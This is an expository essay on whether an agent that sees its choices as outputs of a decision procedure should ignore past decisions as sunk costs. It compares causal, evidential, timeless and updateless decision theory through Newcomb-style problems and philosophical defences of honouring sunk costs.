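# Whether past decisions by one's own decision procedure count as sunk costs

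## Sunk costs, decision procedures and the question

A sunk cost is a past cost that no available option can recover. Last year's rent is sunk for a shop owner deciding whether to close, and so are the hours a student has put into a course she may drop. Economists usually advise ignoring such costs when choosing what to do next. People who let them influence the choice commit what economists and psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy, or the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments kept funding.

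Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Since 2009, several writers have proposed theories that treat a choice as the output of a procedure, a rule that may have run on earlier occasions and that someone else may have predicted. For an agent that sees its choices this way, earlier decisions are in the past, but the rule that produced them is about to produce the next one. It is therefore less clear than it first looks whether the agent should treat those decisions as sunk costs, like last year's rent.

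### The argument for ignoring sunk costs

Steele (1996) explains the economists' doctrine through the definition of cost. The cost of an option is the benefits that the next best option would have brought. Only avoidable costs should therefore affect a decision, and all avoidable costs lie in the future. No current option can avoid a payment made last year, so the payment is not part of any option's cost. The textbook *Psychology in Economics and Business*, quoted by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, goes further and classes the everyday neglect of this rule as irrational.

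The arithmetic behind the doctrine is short. Let v₁, v₂ and so on stand for the future benefits minus the future costs of each option, and let c be the sunk cost. Counting everything, option 1 is worth v₁ − c and option 2 is worth v₂ − c. The difference between them is

(v₁ − c) − (v₂ − c) = v₁ − v₂,

so removing c leaves the order of the options unchanged. The same holds if v₁ and v₂ are expected values, that is, averages weighted by probability.

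Suppose a couple has put down a non-refundable deposit of 40 on a hall that costs 100, so 60 remains to pay. They then find an equally good hall for 50. The party is worth 200 to them in either place. The first hall leaves them with 200 − 60 − 40 = 100 and the second with 200 − 50 − 40 = 110. Leaving the deposit out of both figures gives 140 and 150, so the second hall is better by 10 either way. Someone who commits the sunk cost fallacy charges the 40 only to the second hall, because moving would "waste" it, and so compares 140 with 110. If the owner of the first hall would instead refund 25 on cancellation, only 15 of the deposit is sunk. The other 25 counts in favour of moving, because the couple gets it back only if they cancel.

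Time can be a sunk cost, just as money can. An economist writing for Econlib in November 2023 described deleting a finished blog post after concluding that publishing it would do his reputation more harm than good. The hours he had spent on it were gone either way.

The argument rests on two conditions. One is that the sunk amount subtracts equally from the value of each option, which can fail when a payment makes the agent noticeably poorer. For example, a woman who values money by its logarithm, so that each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, might be offered an even chance of winning 30 or losing 18. If she has 100, she accepts, because 130 × 82 = 10,660 exceeds 100 × 100 = 10,000. (Comparing these products is equivalent to comparing average logarithms.) After spending 80 she has 20 left, and she refuses, because 50 × 2 = 100 is less than 20 × 20 = 400. The earlier expense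 changed her choice only by reducing her present wealth, and losing the same 80 to a thief would have had the same effect. When the sums are small relative to the agent's wealth, this effect is negligible and value can be counted directly in money.

The other condition is that c is the same number whichever option one evaluates. This seems obvious for a bill already paid, but not when some past quantity depended on a forecast of the present choice. The main theories of decision disagree about those cases.

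### Decision procedures and four theories

A decision procedure is the rule, mathematically a function, that turns an agent's memories and observations into a choice. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine themselves as a decision algorithm with access to its own source code S and to a string X, which represents all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm's decision is the output string Y that it chooses.

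A function returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, so anyone who runs an exact copy of the agent on the agent's own input learns what the agent will do. Different inputs can still lead to different outputs under the same rule. A procedure that decides on Monday whether to begin something, and on Friday whether to continue, has a different input on Friday because its memory now includes a record of Monday's output. A policy assigns a choice to every input the procedure might receive. With two possible inputs and two choices at each, there are four policies.

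Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for theories of decision. *Timeless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this literature first appeared, describes one version. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. Omega, an almost perfect predictor, has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

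Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent cannot now change what is in the box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so an agent following CDT takes both. The term 1,000,000p cancels when the two values are compared, as the sunk cost did.

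Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Suppose Omega is right 99 times in 100. The expected gain is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 given that the agent takes one box, and 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000 given that it takes both. The probability of a full box now differs between the two acts, so the term no longer cancels. The agent therefore takes one box, as it would for any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

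Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it runs, wherever that computation occurs. If Omega made its prediction by simulating the agent, the simulation and the agent computed the same thing, so a single output determines both what the agent takes and what Omega put in the box. The agent therefore takes one box. *Timeless Decision Theory* adds this to the causal diagrams that CDT uses by representing the decision-maker as a computational process whose result can also appear elsewhere in the diagram.

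Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that is best by its prior, the probabilities it started with, without discarding the possibilities that observation has ruled out. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent following CDT or EDT instead picks the best act by its beliefs after observation. In Newcomb's problem, the policy of taking one box has the higher expected value from the start, so the UDT agent takes one box as well. TDT and UDT agree here because the agent sees nothing that reveals what the opaque box holds before it chooses. They can recommend different choices when the agent does learn the contents first. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published later, an agent chooses the best output for its decision function. According to LessWrong, FDT leaves open whether the agent should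 update on its observations.

Decision theorists disagree about which of these agents chooses rationally. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, holds that CDT and EDT fail systematically on problems of this kind while TDT consistently wins. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects winning in this sense as the test of rationality. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million while most who take both leave with $1,000. He still holds that taking both is the rational choice, because a person standing in front of the boxes is certain to get $1,000 more that way. The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the debate between the forum's theorists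 and their academic critics as an impasse.

### How the question arose

The worry about sunk costs came from a LessWrong thread that Kaj Sotala opened on 31 March 2014 for people to ask about articles they had not understood. One reader sensed a contradiction between a decision theory that aims to be timeless and the instruction to ignore sunk costs because they are in the past, but feared having misunderstood both ideas.

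One respondent allowed that the contradiction might be genuine and that ignoring sunk costs might be wrong, and asked for a simple decision problem in which the two conflict. This was sensible because the word "timeless" doesn't by itself establish whether they do.

Another commenter denied the conflict, arguing that the "timeless" part of the theory concerns predictions. Omega's prediction and the agent's choice have a common earlier cause, the state of the agent's brain or program, and the agent does better by reasoning as if its choice settled the prediction. An ordinary sunk cost involves no such predictor. In the commenter's example, an earlier decision had reduced a resource from 5 units to 3. The agent can now spend 1 unit to get 2 utilons (units of utility), or 2 units to get 5. The missing 2 units are not part of either option, and pretending that the present choice could affect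 the past would not restore them.

This is right about the case it describes, but a single case can involve both a past payment and a past prediction. The predictor need not resemble Omega. An investor who puts money into a venture because she expects to see it through has acted on a forecast of her own later choice. If she is good at such forecasts, the venture's existence is connected with whether she later decides to continue or give up, so the denial does not apply to her case.

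Five years earlier, Zack Davis (2009) had raised a different tension on the same forum in *Escaping Your Past*, a sequel to his post on the sunk cost fallacy. He wrote that we need our past for induction, but the sunk cost rule requires us to forget it. He imagined a job applicant who has been expelled four times, fired three times and convicted of two felonies. She tells the employer that all this is behind her, that sunk costs have no place in her decision theory, and that the best thing she can do now is work hard. The employer asks why anyone should believe her. Davis then asked readers why they should believe themselves when they make the same promise, given how many people have made it and broken it.

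A commenter, pangloss, saw no conflict between disregarding past costs when adding up what an option will cost and remembering them when predicting future costs. His example was a vendor who keeps botching the job. To add some numbers, vendor A quotes 100 and vendor B, who is reliable, quotes 120. A has botched three of the last four jobs, and fixing a botched job costs 40. If that frequency is the buyer's best guess about the next job, A's expected cost is 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 130, so B is the better choice. The calculation includes A's failure rate but not the money the buyer lost on the three botched jobs, and the failure rate would matter just as much if another customer had borne those losses.

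That answers the tension as far as costs go, but the applicant's position is more awkward than the buyer's because the record is her own. The buyer can predict what the vendor will do and then choose, while the applicant has to predict her own conduct while deciding on it. Another commenter on Davis's post suspected that most people still give different answers to "What should I do?" and "What would I do?"

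### A project in two stages

The following investment problem involves a past payment, a past decision and a present choice. A firm can start a project for 80, or decline and end with 0. If it starts, it then learns whether the market is good (probability 0.6) or bad (probability 0.4), and either finishes the project for another 30 or stops. A finished project is worth 200 in a good market and 25 in a bad one, and an unfinished project is worth nothing.

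| Path through the tree | Probability of the market, if the firm starts | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not start | – | 0 |
| Start, good market, finish | 0.6 | 200 − 80 − 30 = 90 |
| Start, good market, stop | 0.6 | −80 |
| Start, bad market, finish | 0.4 | 25 − 80 − 30 = −85 |
| Start, bad market, stop | 0.4 | −80 |

Once the firm has started and seen a bad market, it can ask two questions. One is whether the 80 it paid should weigh in the choice between finishing and stopping. The other is whether the earlier output of its decision procedure, "start", is fixed while the procedure works out what to do next. Common definitions of the fallacy blur these questions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Sunk cost fallacy* describes past investment of time, energy, money or some other resource wrongly interfering with the present decision. Gwern's essay *Sunk Cost* instead describes the influence of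 past decisions, where an agent passes over the option with the highest marginal return and takes another "because he chose option Y many times before".

The answers can also differ. A manager might regard every earlier decision as settled and still finish a losing product because she cannot bear to have spent 80 on nothing. Another might give the 80 no weight but doubt that the decision to start was independent of her present decision, since the firm began the project based on how it expected to act in this situation.

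The two questions are connected because whether the past cost is a constant term can depend on whether a theory holds the procedure's output fixed. The firm paid 80 because its procedure's output was "start". If a theory holds that output fixed, −80 appears in the values of both finishing and stopping, so it cancels. If a theory lets the output vary with what the agent is now choosing, the values of some alternatives may include −80 and others 0, so the cancellation needs a separate argument.

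## What it means to honour a sunk cost

A firm that finishes a losing project honours a sunk cost only if it would have chosen differently had it not made the earlier payment. It might have finished anyway because the remaining work was cheap, or because customers might sue if it stopped. The philosopher Ryan Doody (2020) defines the term in this way in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*. An agent honours sunk costs if she chooses one option over another but, holding all else fixed, would have been disposed to choose the other had the costs not been sunk.

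### The opera ticket

Doody's main example is a $100 opera ticket that the holder cannot return or transfer. She bought it two weeks ago, and on the night of the performance she would rather stay at home. If she had found the ticket instead of buying it, she would stay at home without hesitation. If she goes because she paid for it, she honours a sunk cost.

Losing the money is not enough to make people feel they ought to go. In another of Doody's cases, someone asks at the opera's ticket booth for change for a $1,000 bill. The clerk mistakenly hands over nine $100 bills and a ticket that looks like a tenth bill. This person has also lost $100 and got a ticket, but Doody would feel no pressure to use the ticket. Similarly, no one who has paid for fire insurance feels pressure to burn the house down.

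One explanation is that someone who deliberately buys a ticket forms an intention to go and then feels bound by it. Doody tests this with two versions of buying an opera ticket. In the first, which he calls Binding, the buyer finds opera tedious but wants to become someone who enjoys it, so she buys the ticket to make herself go, whatever she feels like on the night. (Robert Nozick defended a tendency to honour sunk costs partly because people can use it for this kind of self-control.) In the second, Betting, she buys the ticket only to have the option of going if she feels like it. Staying at home then breaks no plan, but Doody thinks she may still feel she ought to go, though he allows that other people's intuitions may differ. He also thinks many classic examples are bets, such as Concorde, which Britain and France presumably wanted only if it would make money.

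People sometimes honour a sunk cost by giving up on a project. *Rationalizing the Past* (Eyster 2002) describes an experiment by Chip Heath with people who had invested $6.58 in a project and then learned that they needed to invest another $1.55 to get a return of $6.66. The further investment would have gained them $5.11, but 58 per cent refused to make it. Nobody refused in a control group that had the same opportunity without the earlier investment.

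### Separability

The phrase "holding all else fixed" is needed to exclude some choices that depend on a past purchase. Suppose the ticket holder does want to see the opera, and a ticket at the door would cost $1,000. Without her $100 ticket she would stay at home, so her choice depends on the purchase. But she isn't honouring a sunk cost, because the purchase has made it cheaper for her to go tonight. Doody excludes this case by comparing her actual choice with the one she would make in a truncated decision tree, which starts tonight with her still able to go without paying more.

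This comparison involves separability, the principle that a choice at a point in a decision tree should match the choice one would make if the tree began there. Someone who has bought an opera ticket and goes, but would stay at home in the truncated tree that begins at that choice, appears to violate separability. Doody says "appears" because it is unclear what the truncated tree should keep from the original. If she would feel guilty about wasting a ticket she had paid for, and the truncated tree includes that guilt, she may go in both trees and so not violate separability.

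### Three tests

Doody's cases suggest three tests for whether an earlier cost or decision affects a present choice, although the tests themselves are not his.

- The amount test: would the choice change if the agent had spent more, less or nothing?
- The cut-off test: would it change if the tree began at the present point, with the same options, wealth and beliefs?
- The decider test: would it change if someone else had made the earlier decision and the loss were the same?

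Eyster also describes an experiment close to the amount test, which Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer ran at the Ohio University Theatre. They randomly gave some buyers of $15 season tickets a discount of $2 or $7. Those who paid full price attended 4.11 of the first five plays on average, against 3.32 for those who got $2 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. Getting a discount lowered attendance, but its size made almost no difference. Attendance at the last five plays hardly differed between the groups.

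The philosopher Robert Bass, in *Sunk Costs*, gives a useful comparison for the cut-off test. A couple has paid a non-refundable $100 deposit for a weekend at a resort. Halfway there, both feel unwell and would rather be at home. A second couple is at the same point on the road with the same preferences and expectations, but paid no deposit and had $100 less to begin with. If the first couple drives on and the second turns back, only how each couple came to be without the $100 can explain the difference.

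Max Bazerman and colleagues ran a version of the decider test. They asked half their subjects to promote one of three managers, then showed all the subjects evidence that the promoted manager had performed badly. As Eyster reports, those who had made the promotion offered the manager an average raise of 9.72 per cent, and the others 8.87 per cent. In professional basketball, Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber similarly found that teams gave players more time on court the earlier they had picked them in the draft, after allowing for ability, and that the effect was much weaker once a player had moved to another team. But a team may draft a player because it overestimates him, and then learn slowly. It would then play him more than a new team would because it thinks he is better, even if it ignored the draft pick it had used on him.

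The three tests can give different results. The woman in the earlier wealth example refused a gamble after spending 80 of her 100, though she would have accepted it if she had spent nothing, so her choice changes on the amount test. It doesn't change on the cut-off test, because she would also refuse if the decision tree began with her present 20. Nor would it change if someone else had decided to spend the money.

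A promise gives a different pattern. In a slight variation on a case of Bass's, a man promises to take in his neighbour's post and then falls ill. Even allowing for the neighbour's annoyance, he would slightly prefer to stay in bed, but he gets up because he promised. He would stay in bed if he faced the same choice that morning without any earlier promise, or if his brother had made the promise without asking him. Yet he has spent nothing, so there is no past expense whose size we could vary.

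Suppose a new mayor inherits a half-built public garden that volunteers have spent 5,000 hours on. She finishes it for their sake. She would have dropped it if they had spent only 50 hours on it, or if the town had acquired it in the same state without doing any work. She didn't make the earlier decision, but she would still finish the garden if she had.

| Case | Amount test | Cut-off test | Decider test |
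| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing a gamble after spending 80 of 100 | Changes | Same | Same |
| Taking in the post after a promise | No amount to vary | Changes | Changes |
| Finishing the volunteers' garden | Changes | Changes | Same |

The cut-off test is the closest to Doody's definition, but the promise example shows that a choice can change under this test even when there is no sunk cost to honour. An agent following updateless decision theory can also choose differently in the full tree and the truncated one without having a sunk cost. The decider test is the relevant one for decision procedures. If an agent continues because her own procedure produced the earlier decision, it should matter to her which procedure produced it. The mayor's reason is about the volunteers' work, so it doesn't matter to her which procedure produced the decision.

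### Caring about how the past turns out

Thomas Kelly defended choices like the mayor's in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004). According to the philosopher Brian Weatherson's blog post *Sunk Costs* (2004), Kelly's main idea is that later events partly determine the value of an action. Someone can therefore have a reason to act now because doing so redeems something in the past. In one of Kelly's examples, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), a person might prefer that others' significant sacrifices for a valuable end not be in vain.

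Weatherson found the idea interesting but thought that Kelly needed a fuller account of which past actions are worth redeeming. For example, the Boston Red Sox kept playing the hitter Tony Clark long after he had shown that he would not justify his $5 million salary. Acquiring him was not a sacrifice that later games could redeem.

Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, offers an account that could separate such cases. On this account, people pursue aims over long periods, and an action is better for them if it contributes to success in a worthwhile aim. Success and failure matter more when the person has put in more effort and skill. What someone does later can change what an earlier action contributed, though it can't change the earlier events. Kauppinen borrows Arthur Danto's example that nobody in 1618 could have known the Thirty Years War had begun,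 because that depended on the following three decades.

In one of Kauppinen's cases, a scientist has spent nine years on a successful campaign against feeding a company's genetically modified corn to cattle. A university and the same company have now each offered her a job. If she joins the company, she will have to give up the campaign, and her gains will soon be lost. Kauppinen stipulates that she would do equally well in either job and could take a pill to forget her past. Anyone in her position would have a moral reason to refuse the company. Kauppinen argues that she also has a self-interested reason to refuse, since accepting would undo her own achievement.

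An action can honour a sunk cost without continuing the original project. Another of Kauppinen's characters, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction, can choose between two equally good charities, one of which works with young people who have the same problem. Choosing that charity lets him put his lost years to some use, although he had no such plan when he was drinking.

Kauppinen doesn't extend this defence to concert tickets. Someone who has paid $120 to see one band, and is then given a ticket for a band she prefers, should use the second ticket. Buying a ticket barely counts as pursuing an aim, so using it makes no noteworthy difference to the value of having bought it. Kauppinen calls a past investment a sunk cost only if nothing the agent can do now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value. In the ordinary sense, the scientist's nine years are sunk too, because she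 can't get them back in either job, so the dispute with economists is partly about what "sunk cost" means. But someone who counted only the scientist's future benefits would have to call the two jobs equally good for her, and Kauppinen denies that they are.

Doody's own defence does apply to the ticket case. On his definition, a person suffers diachronic misfortune when her series of choices leads to an outcome she likes less than one she could have reached by choosing differently. If the ticket holder stays at home, she has plainly suffered it, since she could have stayed at home and kept the $100. If she goes, other people can't tell whether she has suffered it, because for all they know she wanted to see the opera all along. Doody argues that people want to be able to tell a plausible story in which they have not suffered diachronic misfortune, and that this gives the ticket holder a reason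 to go.

This would explain why people feel no pressure to honour some sunk costs. Someone who rents an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and gets perfect weather feels no pressure to wear it, because everyone can see that the bet failed. It would also explain the pressure in the Betting case, which Doody doubts comes from a wish to redeem past sacrifices.

Doody holds that people now want to look successful for its own sake rather than for future benefits, such as being chosen as a partner, though he accepts that the desire may have evolved because of those benefits. In the same way, people enjoy sweeteners that contain none of the calories that made a taste for sweetness useful. He cites several studies in which people were more likely to honour sunk costs when they felt responsible for the original mistake. He calls this evidence "far from conclusive" because rival explanations also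 fit it.

### Eyster's model

Eyster puts a similar motive into a formula. Let g be the agent's material payoff. Her regret r is the best payoff she could have had by changing her earlier action while keeping her present one, minus the payoff she actually gets. She chooses the present action that maximises

g − ρr,

where ρ, which is zero or more, measures how much she cares about regret compared with payoff.

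Eyster applies this to an example from the economist Richard Thaler. A family has bought basketball tickets for 40 and expects 80 worth of enjoyment from the game. A snowstorm on the day lowers the payoff from going by 100. If the family goes, its payoff is 80 − 40 − 100 = −60. It has no regret about the tickets, since it could not have gone without them. If it stays at home, its payoff is −40. It could have stayed at home without buying tickets and had a payoff of 0, so its regret is 40 and its total payoff is −40 − 40ρ. The family therefore goes when ρ is greater than 0.5.

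If the tickets cost c instead of 40, going is worth −c − 20 and staying at home is worth −c − ρc. The −c cancels as before, leaving −20 for going and −ρc for staying. If ρ is 1, the family goes when the tickets cost 40 and stays at home when they cost 15. It also stays at home if the tree begins on the day of the storm with the tickets in hand, or if a friend bought the tickets, because it has no purchase to regret in either case. Its choice therefore changes on all three tests.

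A family that doesn't foresee its regret can do badly. Suppose ρ is 1 and the probability of snow is 0.45. The family thinks it will stay at home if it snows, so it expects 0.55 × 40 − 0.45 × 40 = 4 from buying the tickets. In fact it will go in the snow, so the expected value of buying is 0.55 × 40 − 0.45 × 60 = −5. A family that predicted its behaviour correctly would buy only if the probability of snow were 0.4 or less.

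### Whether the rule of choice has changed

These defences add a term to each side of the earlier cancellation argument. The defenders in effect compare v₁ − c + w₁ with v₂ − c + w₂, where v₁ and v₂ are still the options' future values, and w₁ and w₂ are the values of how the past turns out under each option. Since w₁ and w₂ can depend on c and differ from each other, they need not cancel. In the family's case, with ρ at 1, w is 0 for going and −40 for staying at home.

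The agent still chooses the option with the highest total, so someone could object that these authors have changed what the agent wants but not how it chooses. Doody considers an objection of this kind. If unused opera tickets exploded, it would be rational for anyone who had bought one to go, but they would be going to stay alive, not because of the money they had spent. Perhaps the person who goes to hide a misfortune is likewise not really honouring a sunk cost.

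Doody replies that the connection is much closer in his account. It is easy to imagine a ticket that doesn't explode, but in the cases where people feel they ought to go, staying at home reveals a misfortune because they have paid for the ticket. Like Kelly, he then distinguishes two senses of "honouring a sunk cost". In the narrow sense, it means acting on the bare fact of having paid, which Doody doubts anyone ever does. In the broad sense, it includes the familiar examples, where it can be rational. He concludes that people don't actually commit a fallacy in either sense. He does accept the textbooks' advice for someone whose main aim is to make as much money as possible.

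This is a good reply about the word "fallacy", but anyone who makes it concedes the point about the rule. The buyer who goes to the opera is maximising expected utility, and her utility depends partly on her past. This also explains why the violation of separability was only apparent. If an outcome includes whether she has wasted $100, a truncated tree without the purchase has different outcomes, so she can choose differently there without being inconsistent.

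Bass argues that the standard theory's case against honouring sunk costs would also condemn keeping a promise, such as a secret promise to a dying person, when breaking it would bring a small gain. The theory's defenders could say that the agent values being a promise-keeper and would stop being one if she broke her word. But another agent could then say that she values being someone who honours sunk costs. Bass suspects that both answers merely redescribe a past event as a present asset. He recommends concluding that the standard theory is incomplete.

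Bass's argument shows that a theory which accepts any coherent preferences can't single out sunk costs for criticism, but it doesn't show that agents need a new rule of choice. In his example, a composer has a reason to finish a symphony because the opening she has already written is worth more as part of a complete work. The version of the theory he criticises counts only current assets and future consequences. Without that restriction, the opening's greater value is part of the value of finishing. Kauppinen also keeps expected utility, but adds that a rational preference needs a good reason behind it. Kauppinen would therefore criticise the concert-goer who uses her $120 ticket, while Doody might not, because they disagree about which preferences are reasonable.

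The four main decision theories all allow such preferences, because each takes the agent's utilities as given. Suppose the probability of snow is 0.3 and ρ is 1. On the day of the storm, going is worth −60 and staying at home −80, so a family following causal or evidential decision theory goes. An updateless family compares whole policies. Buying the tickets and going in any weather is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10, buying them and going only in clear weather is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 80 = 4, and not buying is worth 0, so this family also goes in the snow. A timeless family does the same. Buying was worthwhile whichever way it expected to act in a storm, so the purchase did not depend on its present choice. If ρ is 0, all four families stay at home.

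In a comment on Weatherson's post, Matt Weiner asked whether many arguments for taking one box in Newcomb's problem would also support the sunk cost fallacy. Kelly's defence of honouring sunk costs doesn't depend on those arguments, because it relies on an agent caring about the past, which she can do even if the past is the same whichever option she takes. The arguments for taking one box concern an agent whose choice is connected with what a predictor has already done, and they apply even if she cares only about the money she will leave with.

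## Causal and evidential decision theory: the past as given

An agent following causal or evidential decision theory scores each act by a weighted average of what might result, and the two theories differ only in the weights. Let a be an act the agent could choose, and e everything it remembers and observes. Let k be a hypothesis about how the things it cares about depend causally on what it does now. In Newcomb's problem there are two such hypotheses, one with a full opaque box and one with an empty box. Write u(k, a) for the utility of doing a if k is true. Under CDT, the agent chooses the act with the highest value of

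U(a) = Σ P(k | e) u(k, a),

where P(k | e) is the probability of k given the evidence and the sum covers every hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis proposed a formula of this form in 1981. Under EDT, the agent chooses the act with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(k | a, e) u(k, a).

The extra a means that the agent also treats its own act as evidence, so P(k | a, e) can differ between acts, while P(k | e) is the same for every act. An Alignment Forum article, *Causal decision theories*, describes the causal rule in terms of time. The agent imagines the universe as it will exist at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and works out the consequences.

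### Why a known payment cancels

Suppose the agent knows that it has paid c. Every hypothesis it still considers possible then includes the payment, whichever act it supposes it will choose. If v(k, a) is the value of what is still to come, then u(k, a) = v(k, a) − c. Putting this into the CDT formula gives

U(a) = Σ P(k | e) v(k, a) − c Σ P(k | e) = Σ P(k | e) v(k, a) − c,

because the probabilities sum to 1. The EDT weights may differ between acts, but for each act they also sum to 1, so

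V(a) = Σ P(k | a, e) v(k, a) − c.

Under both theories, the agent subtracts c equally from the value of every option. Anything the agent learned from the payment is part of e, which it uses to evaluate every option.

In the bad market of the two-stage project, finishing nets 25 − 30 = −5 from this point on and quitting nets 0, whether the firm paid 8, 80 or 800 to start. A firm following either theory therefore quits. Under EDT, supposing that the firm finishes could only change the probabilities of things it doesn't know, and it already knows what it paid, the state of the market and what a finished project is worth.

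### When the agent doesn't know the past

The two theories can disagree about a past payment if the agent has forgotten how much it was. Under CDT the agent subtracts its expected payment, which is the same for every act. Under EDT it subtracts the expected payment given the act.

A manager can't remember whether a project cost 20 or 80 to start, and thinks the two equally likely. She knows that people with her habits finish 80 per cent of projects that cost 80 to start and 20 per cent of those that cost 20. Finishing this one would bring in 10 more than the remaining cost. Her expected past payment is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 given that she finishes, and 32 given that she quits. Under EDT, finishing is therefore worth 10 − 68 = −58 and quitting −32, so she quits. Under CDT, the expected past payment is 50 either way, so finishing is worth −40 and quitting −50, and she finishes. If she learns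 what the project cost to start, finishing is better by 10 under both theories.

Quitting looks like a mistake here, since it loses 10 and can't reduce what she paid. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) discusses a case with the same structure. A parasite attracts its hosts to cats, and an agent with an even chance of having it must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Infected agents pet the kitten 80 per cent of the time and healthy ones 20 per cent. Under EDT, petting is worth −7 and not petting −2, because petting is a sign of infection. Under CDT, the values are −4 and −5, so the agent pets the kitten.

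*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) mentions a defense of EDT by Ellery Eells, who argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge will usually avoid such mistakes. If the manager has noticed how strongly she feels drawn to finish, she may already have learned from that feeling everything about the payment that she could learn from her choice.

Soares and Fallenstein offer a case that this reply doesn't cover. An agent fears a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends a message asking for $100 million if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay on getting the message, but not both. The agent knows all this. Once the message arrives, paying implies that there is no scandal, so under EDT the agent pays, although paying does nothing to prevent one. Knowing its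 own motives perfectly wouldn't help, because the link between paying and there being no scandal comes from how the researcher decides whether to send the message.

People who favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem will see more merit in treating an act as evidence about an unknown prediction. Suppose that before the firm began its project, a bank forecast whether the firm would finish in a bad market, and put 50 in an account for the firm if the forecast was yes. The forecast is right with probability 0.9, whether the firm finishes or quits. The market is bad and the firm hasn't seen the balance. Under EDT, finishing is worth −5 + 0.9 × 50 = 40 and quitting is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the firm finishes a project that loses money from here on. Under CDT, if p is the probability that the account is full, finishing is worth 50p − 5 and quitting is worth 50p, so the firm quits. The 80 doesn't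 affect either choice.

If the firm reads the balance first, it quits under both theories. If the account holds 50, the firm ends with 45 by finishing and 50 by quitting. If the account is empty, it ends with −5 by finishing and 0 by quitting. The forecast is now part of e, so no act the firm considers can be further evidence about it. An agent following EDT therefore treats the past as open only where it doesn't know what happened.

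### Evaluating acts and evaluating policies

Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to agents that make a series of choices. In their model, an agent acts, observes something, and acts again, for a fixed number of steps. A hidden state s, such as the contents of a sealed box, may be connected with both what the agent observes and what it does. Let h be the history so far, including the agent's own past actions. In the first evidential version, the value of an act a is

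V(h, a) = Σ P(x | h, a) (u(x) + V(h, a, x)),

where x is the next observation and V(h, a, x) is the value of continuing with the agent's policy from there. The sum includes only utility still to come. A past cost doesn't even need to cancel, because it never enters the formula. Past actions matter only through h, as evidence about the hidden state.

The causal version replaces P(x | h, a) with P(x | h, do(a)). Here do(a), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams, means supposing that something sets the act from outside, so that the act carries no information about its causes. Everitt and colleagues show that the two versions differ only in the probabilities they assign to the hidden state. An EDT agent uses P(s | h, a), while a CDT agent uses P(s | h).

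In a second version of evidential decision theory, the agent conditions on its entire future policy as well as its next act. The two versions differ in a form of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent's policy is to look and then take only the opaque box, whatever is inside. Looking by itself is no evidence about the contents, so an agent that evaluates one act at a time values this policy at $500,000. An agent that conditions on the whole policy values it at $990,000, because the opaque box is usually full for agents who will take only that box.

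The agent wouldn't stick to this policy. After seeing a full box, it would compare $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and take both. Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent will still want to follow at each later step, so under either evidential version the agent refuses to look and takes one box. A "policy" here covers only the choices still ahead, so the actions in h are as fixed for this agent as for one that evaluates single acts.

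Everitt and colleagues prove that under CDT, intervening on the whole policy gives the next observation the same probabilities as intervening on the next act alone, because interventions aren't evidence. In the version of Newcomb's problem with looking, the agent takes both boxes regardless and doesn't care whether it looks.

But h also appears in the causal agent's probabilities, so the agent treats an act as evidence about the past once the act is over, though not while choosing it. After taking both boxes, the agent should conclude that the opaque one is probably empty. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post by Wolfgang Schwarz on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, discusses a challenge to CDT for which this matters. The simplest argument for taking both boxes relies on the principle that one shouldn't choose an act knowing that some identifiable alternative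 would leave one better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a corresponding principle for sequences of choices.

The following example shows how an agent following CDT can violate the second principle. The opaque box holds 100 or nothing, the transparent box holds 10, and the predictor is right nine times in ten. After taking one or both boxes, but before opening them, the agent must choose between two bets. Bet R pays 25 if the prediction was right and costs 75 if it was wrong. Bet W pays 75 if the prediction was wrong and costs 25 if it was right.

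Whichever boxes it has taken, the agent will think the prediction was probably right and choose R, which is then worth 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 75 = 15, against −15 for W. Suppose it foresees this and starts out thinking the two predictions equally likely. Taking both boxes and then R gives 110 − 75 = 35 if it was predicted to take one box, and 10 + 25 = 35 if it was predicted to take both. Taking one box and then R gives 125 or −75, an average of 25. So the agent takes both boxes and gets 35 for certain. Taking one box and then W would have given it 75 for certain, either 100 − 25 or 0 + 75.

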